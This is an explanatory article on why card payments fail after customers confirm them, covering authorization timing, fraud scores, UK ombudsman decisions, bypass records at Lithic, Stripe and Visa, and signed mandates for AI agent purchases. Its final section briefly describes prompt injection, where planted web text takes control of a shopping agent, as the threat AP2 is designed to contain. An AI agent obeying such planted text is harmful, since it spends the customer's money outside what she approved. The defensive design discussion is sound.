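# When automated safety filters ignore human confirmation, from card fraud blocks to AI refusals

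## What happens when a card payment is declined as suspected fraud?

A bank's fraud system declines a card payment and texts the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine. The customer answers yes and tries again, but the payment still fails.

Card fraud controls are automated systems that check payments for signs of theft and refuse those that look too risky. Sometimes they wrongly classify a legitimate payment as fraud and refuse it, which the industry calls a false decline. Any such system will produce some false declines, but a repeat refusal is more surprising because the customer has by then given a confirmation, an explicit statement that the payment should go ahead. Banks do intend the confirmation to work. WSFS Bank, in the United States, tells customers they can usually try again within 5–10 minutes of replying, once it has updated the alert in its fraud system. Knowing who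 decides on a payment, what information they have, and how long they have to decide helps explain how a confirmation could fail.

### From the checkout to the issuer and back

Suppose a customer buys a $600 camera from an online shop. She types in her card details, and the shop (the merchant) sends them to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer puts the request into a standard format and passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network uses the card number to identify the issuer, the bank or company that issued the card and decides whether to approve the payment. This request for approval is called an authorization, and the issuer's answer travels back to the shop along the same route. According to Cross River's *Card transaction flow*, a US bank's guide to these steps, the whole trip typically takes milliseconds.

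Each party sees a different part of the purchase. The merchant knows what is in the basket and whether the customer has shopped there before, and it can run its own fraud checks, such as how often the same device or internet address has appeared recently. The network sees payments from many shops and banks. The issuer knows the account's balance and limits and whether the card is active.

The issuer receives limited information about the purchase itself. Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)*, a manual from a company that supplies card-issuing technology, lists the data sent with each request: the amount, the merchant's name, line of business and location, how the card details were entered, a risk score from the network, and the result of any identity check. The location can be unreliable, since online merchants sometimes put a web address or phone number in the city field. The issuer can't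 tell from this data that the customer is buying a camera, or has been planning to buy it for a month.

When an issuer declines a payment, Visa's network rules (2024) require it to send the code that most accurately reflects the reason. Code 59 stands for suspected fraud. The rules treat this decline as provisional. The code belongs to a group meaning that the issuer cannot approve the payment at this time, and the merchant may resubmit the request up to 15 times in 30 days. After a stolen-card code, the merchant must never try the same card again.

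Payments also fail for many reasons other than fraud. *Issuing authorizations*, a guide for companies that issue cards through the payments firm Stripe, has separate entries for insufficient funds, spending limits, failed verification and a decision that came too late, among others.

### The score and the rules on top of it

The risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to each payment. Developers train the model on past payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and it learns which combinations of features tended to go with fraud. Visa's *Risk Essentials*, a product page for issuers, describes a score that draws on more than 500 attributes of a payment and up to two years of account history, computed in about a millisecond. With that many inputs, nobody can easily say why a particular payment scored as it did. Unit's *Card Fraud Monitoring*, a guide from a firm that helps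 other companies offer cards, notes that the same activity can score very differently at 3 p.m. and 3 a.m.

Issuers use rules, which they can write and test themselves, to determine what happens to a payment with a given risk score. One sample rule in Lithic's *Authorization Challenges* applies to payments above $500 with a risk score above 700, on a scale from 0 to 999. That rule would apply to the $600 camera at a score of 720, but not to a $450 camera with the same score.

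When one of Lithic's rules calls for asking the customer about a payment and another calls for declining it, Lithic applies the strictest result, so the payment fails and the customer isn't asked. A missing risk score can also count against the customer, because a Lithic rule that depends on the score treats a missing one as a match. Visa does restrict issuers, forbidding them to block every payment from a given place or type of merchant, with exceptions for local law and for an immediate fraud threat.

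The score and the rules together lead to one of four outcomes: approve the payment, approve it and ask the cardholder about it, decline it and ask, or decline it and block the whole card. In Unit's account of how Visa monitors cards on its platform, these outcomes correspond to four levels of risk.

| Risk level | The payment | The card | Contact with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Goes through | No change | None |
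| Mild | Goes through | No change | Visa asks whether it was genuine |
| High | Declined | No change | Visa asks whether it was genuine |
| Severe | Declined | Blocked | Visa asks whether it was genuine |

The question to the customer is called a challenge. Visa sends it by email or text and, if she doesn't reply, keeps phoning her for one business day. At mild risk, she loses nothing by answering late, because the shop already has its money. At high risk, Visa has already declined the payment by the time she confirms it. At severe risk, the card is blocked as well, so a new attempt will fail until the block is lifted.

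In Unit's arrangement, Visa scores payments for fraud risk and contacts the customer, while Unit separately checks the card's status, limits and balance. A customer who texts back "yes" may think she is talking to her bank, but several companies' systems are involved between her reply and the next decision.

### Why the issuer cannot wait for a reply

The issuer can't hold the camera payment for a minute or two while the customer looks at her phone, because the card networks require a faster answer. Visa gives an issuer 10 seconds to answer a purchase request, or 5 seconds in Europe. If no answer comes in time, Visa answers in the issuer's place. This is called stand-in processing. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) also send late requests to a stand-in, and they make the issuer liable for every payment the stand-in approves.

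Companies further down the chain get even less time, because those before them have used some of it. Increase, another card platform, gives its clients 4 seconds to decide on an authorization, according to its manual *Real-Time Decisions*. Stripe allows 2. Lithic declines the payment after 6 seconds without an answer but recommends replying within 3, because merchants and acquirers also stop waiting and may cancel a payment shortly after a slow client approves it.

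Lithic gives the cardholder ten minutes to respond to a challenge, but Visa's limit for the issuer is ten seconds. The issuer can't ask the network to wait. It can only approve the payment, sometimes for part of the amount, or decline it. So it declines first and asks the cardholder afterwards, and Lithic says this is why its challenges work that way.

By the time the customer says yes, the payment she is confirming no longer exists. In Stripe's *Fraud challenges*, the automatic response to a YES is "Thanks, please wait a moment and try again." She has to go back to the shop and pay again, which creates a new authorization that passes through the same chain and can fail for other reasons.

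There is time to ask the cardholder a question before an online authorization begins. At that point, the merchant can run a check called 3-D Secure, which verifies that the person paying is the cardholder. She usually notices nothing, but occasionally she has to enter a one-time passcode. She can take her time because the issuer's ten seconds have not started. Visa's rules require strong customer authentication, the European legal standard for such checks, for online payments with cards from the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. In the United States, enrolment is optional, and Stripe reports that issuers there do not consistently enrol their cards because they want to spare customers the friction.

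Passing the check doesn't guarantee approval either. The issuer receives the result as one more piece of information in the request, alongside the risk score. A successful check also moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the issuer, which gives the issuer its own reason to stay cautious.

### How many flagged payments are really fraud?

Fraud systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate payment that the system flags as fraud, and it becomes a false decline if the system refuses it. A false negative is a fraudulent payment that gets through. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

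Take 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The system flags 80 of the frauds and, along with them, 320 legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 320 | 99,580 | 99,900 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Precision is 80 divided by 400, or 20%, so one flagged payment in five is fraud. Yet the system has flagged only 320 of the 99,900 good payments, or 0.32%. A bank could truthfully advertise the second figure while its customers complain about the first. The figures differ so much because good payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a tiny fraction of the good ones is still more payments than most of the fraudulent ones. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* gives an example in which 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and a system wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones, so it turns away ten times as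 many honest customers as fraudsters.

The proportion of alerts that are false depends heavily on how common fraud is. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 45 papers and found that fraud ranged from 0.004% of payments in one bank's data to 1.84% in a payment gateway's. Suppose the system in the example still caught 80% of frauds and flagged 0.32% of good payments. Its precision would be about 82% at the gateway's rate of fraud, but about 1% at the bank's, with roughly a hundred false alarms for each fraud caught. Precision measured in one card programme is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

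An issuer could flag fewer good payments by setting the threshold higher, but it would then let more fraud through. Better models or more data reduce this tradeoff but don't remove it. The issuer accepts being wrong four times out of five mostly because a missed fraud and a false alarm don't cost it the same. In some of the models that Wickramanayake and colleagues review, a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and a false alarm costs only what the issuer spends to contact the cardholder. For the $600 camera, with a one-in-five chance of fraud, the expected cost of approving the payment is 0.2 × $600, or $120. The expected cost of declining it is 0.8 times the cost of a false alarm. Declining is therefore cheaper whenever a false alarm costs less than $150, and a text message costs far less than that. This calculation leaves out the lost sale and the customer who moves to another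 card, which are harder to price.

The same arithmetic shows why the challenge is worth sending. If the system in the example texted cardholders about all 400 flagged payments, they could truthfully confirm 320 of them. Each of those customers knows for certain whether she made the payment, while the score is only an estimate based on 500 attributes.

### The same structure in AI systems

AI models that refuse requests have much the same parts as a card fraud check, and so do the permission checks on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages for a user. A fast filter makes the decision, and it is either the model itself or a separate classifier (a model that sorts requests or actions into allowed and blocked). A person has more information about the situation than the filter does. That person may be able to respond through a chat reply or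 an approval button, but the response may not reach the next decision. The comparison is weakest on what a confirmation can prove. A bank asks whether the customer made the payment, and sends the question to a phone number it already has. An AI system often can't check who is typing, and the reason for a refusal may be possible harm to someone else, which the user's word can't rule out. Time also matters less, because an agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, while a card payment has to be decided within seconds.

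## Why can a payment fail again after the customer has confirmed it?

Some of the clearest evidence on lost confirmations comes from complaints. In the United Kingdom, a customer who can't settle a dispute with a bank can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and informal alternative to the courts. An investigator gives a first opinion, and if either side rejects it, an ombudsman makes the final decision. The service publishes these decisions under numbers beginning with DRN and refers to each customer by a letter. Many decisions quote the bank's records, sometimes with times to the minute.

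Complaints show how these failures happen, but they don't show how often. A customer whose second attempt works has no reason to complain, and many of those whose second attempt fails probably just pay with another card. Ombudsmen also rule on whether the bank followed its process and treated the customer fairly, not on how well its fraud system works, so a bank can win a case in which a genuine customer confirmed the payment and still couldn't pay. They can't tell a bank to change its security process, which is a matter for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

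### Three payments that failed after a yes

On 1 July 2024 a customer, Mr T, tried to pay £543 with his Santander credit card. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5101763*, Santander's fraud system flagged the payment, and the bank declined it and texted him to ask whether it was genuine. He promptly replied that it was. By his account, he then asked the merchant to take the payment again, but it failed. He phoned Santander, which assured him that it had cleared the payment, but it still failed, and he used a different card.

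Santander said that it can't reprocess a declined payment, so Mr T or the merchant had to start again. Mr T insisted that they had done so, but Santander's records show no second attempt. The ombudsman listened to a call from 2 July in which Mr T tried to pay, the merchant told him the payment had failed, and Santander's agent told him that nothing was appearing on the bank's systems. She had no reason to doubt that he had tried several times, but she thought the fault more likely lay with the merchant and rejected the complaint. Mr T had objected that the same merchant accepted his other card, and the ombudsman did not say how that fitted her explanation.

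The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5088730* describes how Miss M tried to buy a flight ticket online on 8 March 2024 with a credit card from NewDay, a UK card company. NewDay's system flagged the payment as high risk, and NewDay declined it, blocked the card and sent her a text. She confirmed the payment and tried again, but the system flagged the second attempt too. NewDay said online security checks had also failed during the purchase, so it had restricted her online payments until she went through security with a member of staff. She phoned the next day and an agent removed the block. By the time she bought the ticket with another card, the price had gone up.

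NewDay argued that confirming a payment by text "does not authorise the transaction". Its agent told Miss M that a reply would normally have removed the block, but she had to phone because the system had flagged her retry. The ombudsman accepted this. She thought the agent could have explained things a bit better, but she rejected the complaint and didn't make NewDay cover the higher fare.

Halifax declined the third payment, £8.49 to Amazon on 25 September 2025, because the customer, Mr S, had never used the card there. The bank then texted him. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5982146* reports that, according to Halifax's notes, he verified the payment and the bank added an "anti-referral flag" to let him try again. Such a flag is a bypass record, a stored note of the confirmation that stops a rule from blocking the next matching attempt. But Mr S never tried again. He complained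 that his account was obviously fine, since the card had worked in Italy soon afterwards. Halifax answered that he had used chip and PIN there, which carries less risk. Mr S later said he had never received the text. The ombudsman relied on the bank's notes and rejected the complaint.

### How a confirmation gets lost

These cases and others like them suggest five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
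|---|---|
| The confirmation never arrives | The bank's question doesn't reach the customer, or she has no way to answer it |
| It arrives too late | She answers after her last attempt to pay, or after the offer has gone |
| The bank records it, but nothing follows | Nobody makes a new payment, or staff don't actually lift the block |
| It lifts one block and leaves another | A second restriction, which her answer didn't affect, still stops the card |
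| The customer doesn't know what to do next | She thinks her reply has completed the payment |

Customers can't confirm a payment if the bank's question never reaches them. Metro Bank texted a dummy number in its records to contact a man who doesn't own a mobile phone. It knew the text hadn't arrived and tried nothing else, so he learned of the block weeks later in a branch. In *DRN-5997124* the ombudsman upheld his complaint and awarded £100. Lloyds texted a number that no longer worked, but in *DRN-5469701* the ombudsman rejected the complaint because customers have to tell the bank when they change their number. A Barclaycard customer did tell the bank in December 2023, on the day he was trying to pay for a holiday, but *DRN-4688108* records that the new number could take up to a week to reach Visa's separate verification system. The ombudsman found that delay acceptable and approved Barclaycard's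 offer of £125 for a day of problems that included its own technical faults.

Sometimes a bank chooses not to ask the customer to confirm a payment. Tesco Bank has a type of block for which it sends no text and aims to phone the customer within 48–72 business hours. In *DRN-5752332*, this block stopped a man from collecting a hire car at an airport late at night, and he paid £227.39 more to rebook with another card. Halifax had a better reason for not asking in *DRN-5915811*. It stopped a £229 payment after the customer had attempted a two-step identity check, and it didn't contact him because it suspected that someone else might have his contact details and could answer in his place. Both banks won their cases.

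Banks tend to lose complaints when they meant to contact the customer and didn't. HSBC blocked a woman's card in July 2025 without telling her, and she kept trying to use it for three more days because she thought the problem was technical. HSBC had to pay her £100 under *DRN-5982512*. A Royal Bank of Scotland customer, stuck abroad with a blocked card, asked by webchat for someone to call her but didn't speak to the bank until she got home. The ombudsman in *DRN-5883420* set her compensation at £200. The largest award came in *DRN-5015638*, where Halifax refused an automatic payment for a holiday rental and never told the customer, who lost the booking. Halifax had to pay £840.12, or 60% of her losses, partly because UK payment rules require banks to tell customers when they refuse a payment.

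A customer's confirmation can come too late to save the payment. In *DRN-5852507*, a Tesco Bank customer was buying a £40.49 voucher in July 2025. He or the merchant attempted the payment five times between 3.26 and 3.36 pm. Tesco texted him at 3.35 and removed the block when he replied at 4.02. By then all five attempts had failed, and nobody tried again. He thought he had paid, because the merchant had emailed him at 3.26 to say that the purchase was successful. The ombudsman held that Tesco's text, which said "declined", should have alerted him that the payment had failed.

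A customer can clear a block quickly and still lose a booking or delivery. In August 2025, a Halifax customer tried to pay more than £8,000 for a family holiday. Halifax considered the block too serious to clear by text or automated call, so he phoned within about nine minutes, and the bank lifted it 14 minutes later. By then he had lost the booking, and a new one cost £997.71 more. The ombudsman in *DRN-6033447* rejected his complaint, reasoning that the security check would have taken about as long if Halifax had called him. In *DRN-5679244*, first direct blocked a payment that a supermarket had requested in the small hours, and texted the customer while she slept. She cleared the block within minutes of calling, but the shop didn't deliver her groceries that day, and her complaint also failed.

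A confirmed payment may not go through even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Some customers don't try again, as with Mr S at Halifax, and sometimes the bank hasn't removed the block properly. In *DRN-6086994*, the Co-operative Bank declined a £21.50 payment and removed the block about twenty minutes later, once the customer had replied. He didn't use the card again that evening, and the ombudsman, who rejected his complaint, noted that he probably never knew it would have worked. In another Co-operative Bank case, *DRN-5756093*, staff told a man by phone that they had unblocked his card, but they hadn't done it correctly, and his online payments kept failing for about three days. The mistake cost the bank £100. Halifax made a similar mistake in *DRN-5794751*. It told a customer abroad on 7 March 2025 that it had lifted his block, then declined his card the next day. He had already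 found the block baffling because it mainly affected online payments and the card often worked in shops. The compensation came to £250.

A Tesco Bank case closely resembles the NewDay case, where one obstacle remained after the text reply, but it had the opposite result. A man entered the wrong expiry date several times, and Tesco put two blocks on his card, one for the suspicious payment and one for the number of attempts. He confirmed the payment in an automated call, and it went through, but this lifted only the first block. Later that day his card failed at a supermarket, and he had to leave his groceries there while he found a cash machine. Tesco said it had followed its policy. In *DRN-5948391* the ombudsman said the policy had produced an unfair outcome, because all the attempts were for the same payment and the man had now confirmed it. He awarded £100.

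The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because Miss M's second attempt was also for a payment she had just confirmed. One difference is that NewDay's online security checks had failed, which raises doubt about who was using the card, while Tesco's second block was based only on the repeated attempts. But the ombudsman in the NewDay case relied instead on NewDay having followed its process, the argument that failed for Tesco.

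Staff don't always see the remaining block. Virgin Money told a customer that his card had no block on it, but the bank had mistakenly blocked the card's payments to one online marketplace. He couldn't pay the marketplace for almost two months, and the ombudsman awarded him £150 in *DRN-6312262*.

### Failures outside the bank's view

The Santander case doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups. The bank had Mr T's answer, and he knew he had to pay again, but his later attempts apparently never reached the bank, so it couldn't apply his confirmation to them. Something similar probably happened in *DRN-5971869*, where Lloyds found no block of its own and concluded that the card network had declined about half a dozen payments. Lloyds said it doesn't receive the specific reason when the network declines a payment. Phoning the bank is then unlikely to help, and the customer can easily conclude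 that the bank is ignoring her.

These explanations depend on the bank's records being right. In *DRN-5424242*, HSBC told a man who had lost a hotel booking that it had texted him about a suspicious payment, received a "Y" and removed the block. He consistently denied receiving a text. When the ombudsman asked for proof, HSBC found no evidence of a text or a block. The hotel's failed payments, two days earlier, had probably never reached HSBC because someone had entered the wrong card details. HSBC had to pay him a further £150 for misleading him. Mr S at Halifax also denied receiving a text, but in his case the ombudsman had system notes rather than just a letter from the bank. The HSBC case is still a reason to be a little less sure of any account based on one side's logs.

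### Confirming is not authorising

Much of the confusion comes from the word "confirm". Mr T wrote that Santander's text led him to believe that if he replied "Y", "it would be approved by Santander". He thought he was giving permission, but the bank took his reply as information that he, and not a thief, had tried to make the payment. That information can lower the bank's suspicion, but it isn't an instruction to pay.

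"Authorise" also has two meanings. When NewDay said that a text reply doesn't authorise a payment, it meant the issuer's approval. But the ombudsman in an American Express case, *DRN-5224483*, said that a customer authorises a payment by entering card details on the merchant's website and confirming that they want to pay. By that definition, Miss M had authorised the payment for her flight twice before NewDay approved anything.

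A customer's answer to a fraud check may not stop a payment. In January 2024, an American Express customer tried several times to pay for a holiday, thought every attempt had failed, and booked with another card. When American Express asked about the payment, he said that it was genuine but that he no longer wanted it. Two charges, totalling £380.17, still went through. American Express said that it had already processed them when it spoke to him, and that it had asked only about fraud. The ombudsman rejected his complaint.

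A payment can even succeed when the customer fails to confirm it. In *DRN-5028334* a Co-operative Bank customer buying flights failed an identity check at 11.02. The airline took the payment at 11.08 without using the check, and he failed the check again at 11.24. He assumed that no payment could go through unless he passed, so he bought the same flights with another card and paid twice. The bank had to pay him £50 because its terms didn't make clear when a payment counts as authorised, but it didn't have to refund the flights.

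Ombudsmen seem to give more weight to a confirmation that is part of the payment itself. In *DRN-5369052*, a customer said that HSBC had declined an £8.44 purchase in December 2024 even though she had correctly entered three one-time passcodes. HSBC could not provide a record of the passcodes, and it gave shifting technical reasons that it couldn't explain. The ombudsman found her credible and saw no basis for HSBC to decline the payment after "that level of authorisation". He set her compensation at £200, which also covered poor service.

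### What banks tell customers to do next

The customer needs to know that they must pay again, and when. In the £40.49 case, Tesco didn't tell the customer either of these in its texts. It asked him to reply "Y" if the transaction was his, then thanked him and said it would continue to monitor his account. The ombudsman conceded that Tesco could have been clearer, but still rejected the complaint.

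Nationwide does tell customers to retry the payment, but at the end of an automated call. In June 2023 a man tried to buy £985.57 of hotel reward points during a sale. He phoned the number in Nationwide's text and confirmed the payment to a recorded voice. The recording went on to say that he would need to try again, but he may have hung up before that because he realised he wasn't going to speak to a person. The investigator at first sided with him, then changed position when Nationwide produced a transcript, and the ombudsman in *DRN-4604815* rejected the complaint. Customers have little reason to stay on the line after answering the only question, so the end of the call is a poor place to tell them to retry the payment.

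Santander's help page, *Declined Payment*, is inconsistent. Its section on text messages says that after replying "Y" you can "continue banking as normal", but elsewhere the page says you'll likely need to make the payment again. It doesn't say how long to wait.

Two other banks do give a waiting time, in almost identical words, but they count it from different moments. WSFS Bank counts its 5–10 minutes from the customer's reply, while Republic Bank's *If a transaction is declined due to suspected fraud* counts them from the bank's initial call, text or email. If a customer got the text at 3.35 and answered at 4.02, as the Tesco customer did, WSFS Bank's advice would have her try again between 4.07 and 4.12. Republic Bank's would have her try between 3.40 and 3.45, before she had replied. Neither page explains how she would know that the bank has updated its alert, which has to happen before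 she tries again.

A payment can fail again if the customer retries it too soon, and any retry can result in paying twice. Santander advises customers to check first that the company hasn't already taken the payment again. This is sensible because Visa lets merchants resubmit a payment after a suspected-fraud decline, but checking adds another delay for someone trying to secure a fare or hotel room that may be gone in ten minutes.

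## How can a confirmation reach the next decision?

When the customer texts back "yes", the issuer has already declined her payment. Her answer can help only if a system stores it and whatever decides on her next attempt checks it. Card technology suppliers publish manuals explaining how they do this for card programmes, which are businesses that offer cards to their own customers or staff and rely on a supplier to process the payments.

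### How Lithic stores a yes

Lithic documents the whole sequence. If the payment for the $600 camera has a risk score of 720, it triggers a rule that challenges payments above $500 with a score above 700.

1. The payment meets the rule's conditions, so Lithic declines it at once.
2. Lithic texts the customer to ask whether she attempted the payment, or the card programme asks her through its own app.
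3. She has ten minutes to answer.
4. If she answers yes, Lithic creates a bypass record that covers her card at this merchant for 24 hours.
5. She goes back to the shop and pays again. The payment still meets the rule's conditions, but because of the record the rule lets it through.

Several small things can break this sequence. If Lithic has no phone number for the customer, it declines the payment and sends no text. It cuts texts off at 160 characters, which can remove the instruction to reply YES or NO. If a programme asks through its own app and its system is down, Lithic won't send a text instead. An answer after ten minutes has no effect. Once a programme has passed on a "no", it can't change that to a "yes", so a customer who taps "no" by mistake can no longer clear that challenge.

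The record lifts only the rule that led to the question. The card's other rules still apply, including limits on spending, on the number of payments in a given period, and on where the card works. A customer's retries could therefore reach a limit on attempts and cause another block, much like the second block that stopped the Tesco Bank customer after he had confirmed his payment. If one of those rules declines the first attempt outright, Lithic sends no question, so the customer can't create a bypass record.

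A programme can also make these decisions with code on its own server, and in that case Lithic provides no automatic bypass. Lithic sends the server each new payment with the status of the latest challenge for that card and merchant, such as completed, pending or expired, and carries out the decision the code returns. Suppose a programmer writes code that challenges every payment above $500 with a score above 700, but forgets to check the status. A customer who confirms and tries again will be challenged every time, even though the server has received her confirmation.

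### Stripe's and Visa's rules

After a cardholder explicitly confirms a payment, Stripe no longer blocks the retry for being high-risk. It marks the new payment as verified and passes this mark to the card programme. Stripe advises the programme not to apply its own risk controls to such payments, but the programme can ignore this advice.

Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* explains which of a card programme's rules a cardholder can override by confirming a payment. The programme labels each rule either "block" or "block and challenge", and block rules take priority. In Stripe's example, the programme blocks all payments above $1,000 and challenges payments to gaming sites. A cardholder tries to spend $50 on a gaming site, confirms the payment, and succeeds on her second attempt. If she then tries to spend $2,000 at the same site, the block rule stops the payment despite her earlier confirmation.

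One confirmation can satisfy several challenge rules, though. In another of Stripe's examples, its own risk check stops a $90 online purchase and the cardholder confirms it. She then adds an item, bringing the total to $110. The programme challenges payments above $100, but Stripe counts her earlier confirmation and approves the payment. With Lithic's bypass record, she would probably have to confirm again because a different rule now applies.

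Stripe says in its guides that a yes carries over to a "similar" payment, but it doesn't define "similar" or give a time limit. It delivers the challenge texts only to UK and US phone numbers, and only while the cardholder is in one of those countries. A customer on holiday in Spain would get a decline without being asked about the payment.

According to Unit, Visa's fraud monitoring gives the customer a day to answer. If she confirms that all the payments in question are genuine, Visa unblocks the card or, if it had only declined a payment, applies a "temporary partial fraud monitoring override" for 24 hours. Unit doesn't explain which checks remain during the override. If she doesn't answer within the day, Visa can no longer unblock the card. She has to contact the card programme, which asks Unit's support team to review the case.

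Unit also warns that Visa may decline payments without contacting the customer if the card had another fraud case in the past seven days. It mentions no exception for cases the customer has cleared. So a customer who confirms a payment on Monday has an override until Tuesday, but for most of the following week Visa could decline another payment without asking her. She could be worse off than a customer Visa had never suspected, even though she answered promptly and truthfully.

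| | Lithic's automatic bypass | Stripe | Visa, as Unit describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 10 minutes | No limit given | 1 day |
| What a yes covers | The same card at the same merchant | A "similar" payment | Not specified |
| How long it lasts | 24 hours | No limit given | 24 hours |
| What it lifts | The rule that led to the question | The high-risk block and all challenge rules | Part of the fraud monitoring |
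| What can still stop the payment | Every other rule | Block rules, the balance, the programme's own code | Remaining fraud checks, card status, limits, balance |

### How much should one yes cover?

After the customer confirms the $600 camera, a narrow bypass record might cover one payment of exactly $600 to the same shop within an hour, while a broad one might cover any payment on the card for a week. Both examples are invented, and Lithic's record falls between them. The table assumes that each later payment would normally trigger a challenge and that no other rule applies.

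| What happens next | Narrow record | Lithic's record | Broad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses faster delivery and the total rises to $612 | Challenged again | Approved | Approved |
| The shop sells out and she finds the camera elsewhere for $590 | Challenged again | Challenged again | Approved |
| That evening, a thief tries to spend $900 on her card at the same shop | Challenged | Approved | Approved |
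| Three days later, a thief tries to spend $2,000 at another shop | Challenged | Challenged | Approved |

The narrow record doesn't cover the customer's payment once a $12 delivery charge is added, while the broad one lets a thief spend for a week without being challenged. Lithic's record avoids most of these problems, but it still lets a thief spend $900 at the shop where the customer has just confirmed a payment. A ceiling of 10% above the confirmed amount, or $660, would fix that by letting the $612 payment through while the $900 one still led to a challenge. A programme that runs its own code could add this ceiling, but it would have to store the amount itself, because the challenge status that Lithic sends doesn't include it.

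Lithic matches merchants by ID number, but one business can have several, for example for different branches or websites. If a customer returns to what she thinks is the same shop, her earlier answer may not apply. Matching by name would avoid some of these failures, but a fraudulent shop could then use a familiar name.

A confirmation system needs two time limits, one on how long the customer has to answer and one on how long her answer lasts. A long-lasting answer helps a thief who already has the card number. A long deadline seems less dangerous, since a yes after 30 minutes is about as good evidence of who made the payment as a yes after five. Lithic's ten-minute deadline will exclude customers who are driving or in a meeting. Visa's one-day deadline seems more sensible, though it gives someone who has stolen both the card and the phone longer to reply.

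A programme must also decide which rules a customer's confirmation can override. If it overrides too few, she confirms and still can't pay, but if it overrides them all, anyone holding her phone can lift every limit on the card. A sensible way to decide is by the reason for each rule. The challenge asks whether the customer made the payment, so her answer should lift rules that exist because the issuer doubts it was her. It shouldn't lift an employer's ban on gambling with a company card, because the ban is meant to stop payments that employees make themselves. A programme can use Stripe's two labels to separate these rules, but it has to assign the labels itself. Some payments may also deserve a block even when the customer certainly made them. A later section discusses how far to believe a confirmation.

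Every system that can decline the retry for suspected fraud needs access to the answer, because a system without it can't take the confirmation into account. But when the answer is shared widely, a company may end up relying on weaker evidence than it wanted. In Stripe's $110 example, the programme had chosen to challenge payments above $100, but it accepted a text that another company had sent about a $90 purchase. That's reasonable for a small difference in price, but it would be less reasonable if the programme's own challenge involved a fingerprint check in its app.

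Finally, the reply to the customer should tell her what her answer has done. Lithic's sample reply thanks her and asks her to wait a few moments and retry, but it doesn't mention that her answer lasts for a day and applies only to one merchant. Programmes can write their own reply of up to 160 characters, such as this 137-character one: "Thanks. Please try the same payment again in a few minutes. Your answer covers this shop for 24 hours, but other card limits still apply." However, a thief with her phone would also learn from it where to shop and for how long. If a reply says the payment is approved, she may not realise that she has to pay again, or that another rule could still block the payment.

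### Approval before the decision

A bypass record is necessary only because the customer answers after the decline. If she proves who she is beforehand, the result can be sent with the payment. 3-D Secure, the checkout identity check that sometimes asks for a one-time passcode, works this way. Stripe's *Cardholder authentication using 3D Secure* describes a second question used in the UK and the EU, in which the customer picks one of her recent payments from a list.

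A failed check affects the decision more than a successful one. If the customer fails, Stripe automatically declines the payment, and three consecutive failures in a short time switch off 3-D Secure on her cards for an hour. If she passes, Stripe suggests approving the payment, but it describes the result only as a key input for programmes that make their own decisions, which don't have to approve it.

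An issuer can have good reasons to decline an authenticated payment. The check shows that the person paying could receive the cardholder's code, but it doesn't show that the account has enough money or that the payment is within the card's limits. The issuer also usually becomes liable for fraud as soon as the merchant requests the check, even if the card isn't enrolled and nobody has verified the customer.

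Other authenticated payments fail because of how someone wrote a rule. A programme can use the 3-D Secure result in its Stripe rules. But if a rule blocks online payments above $500 with a high risk score and has no condition for this result, it blocks authenticated payments along with unauthenticated ones. The issuer has received the customer's code, but as with Lithic's challenge status, someone has to write the condition that uses the result.

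3-D Secure also has a kind of bypass, which expires after a certain number or value of payments instead of after a set time. A payment below £30 or €30 may be exempt from Europe's strong authentication rules. According to Stripe, the exemption stops once the customer has used it five times since her last successful check, or once her exempt payments total more than £100 or €100. Someone making €10 payments would face a check on the sixth, and someone making €28 payments would face one on the fifth, after spending €112. A fraud bypass could use the same design to limit what a thief could take without forcing the customer to finish her shopping by a set time.

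### Signed records for purchases by AI agents

3-D Secure is designed for a customer who is at the checkout. An AI agent that shops for her may find the right item while she is asleep. A text asking whether she made the payment is then hard to answer, because she asked for something like that item but may never have seen the final basket. Payment and technology companies are developing signed records of what the customer approved, so that others can check an agent's purchase against them.

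These records use digital signatures. A customer's device holds a secret key and uses it to produce a code for a particular record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that device and that nobody has changed the record since.

Google announced the best documented scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. It is checked by the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, and sometimes by the card network.

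If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the details. The customer then sees both mandates on a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate before it releases the payment details, and the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate before it takes the order. Both mandates contain a code calculated from the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can attach her approval to a different basket, and even adding the $12 delivery charge would require a new signature.

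If the customer is going to be away, she signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs the final versions with its own key. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the customer approves one pair of limited-edition trainers from one merchant for up to $200, and the approval lasts an hour. The agent finds them for $199 and buys them. Open mandates can also set dates, a total budget, or how often the agent may buy. A merchant that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat it as unmet, but can then ask the customer to come back and approve the purchase herself.

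AP2 is strict because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text, such as text on a web page, takes control of an agent. It treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might still make a poor purchase, but AP2 is meant to keep that purchase within the limits the customer signed.

The protocol also handles receipts better than a text message does. The merchant and its payment processor must each return a signed receipt whether they accept or reject a mandate, with an error code if they reject it. An agent may not use the same open mandate for another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This should prevent the double payments that can happen when a person retries without knowing whether the first attempt went through.

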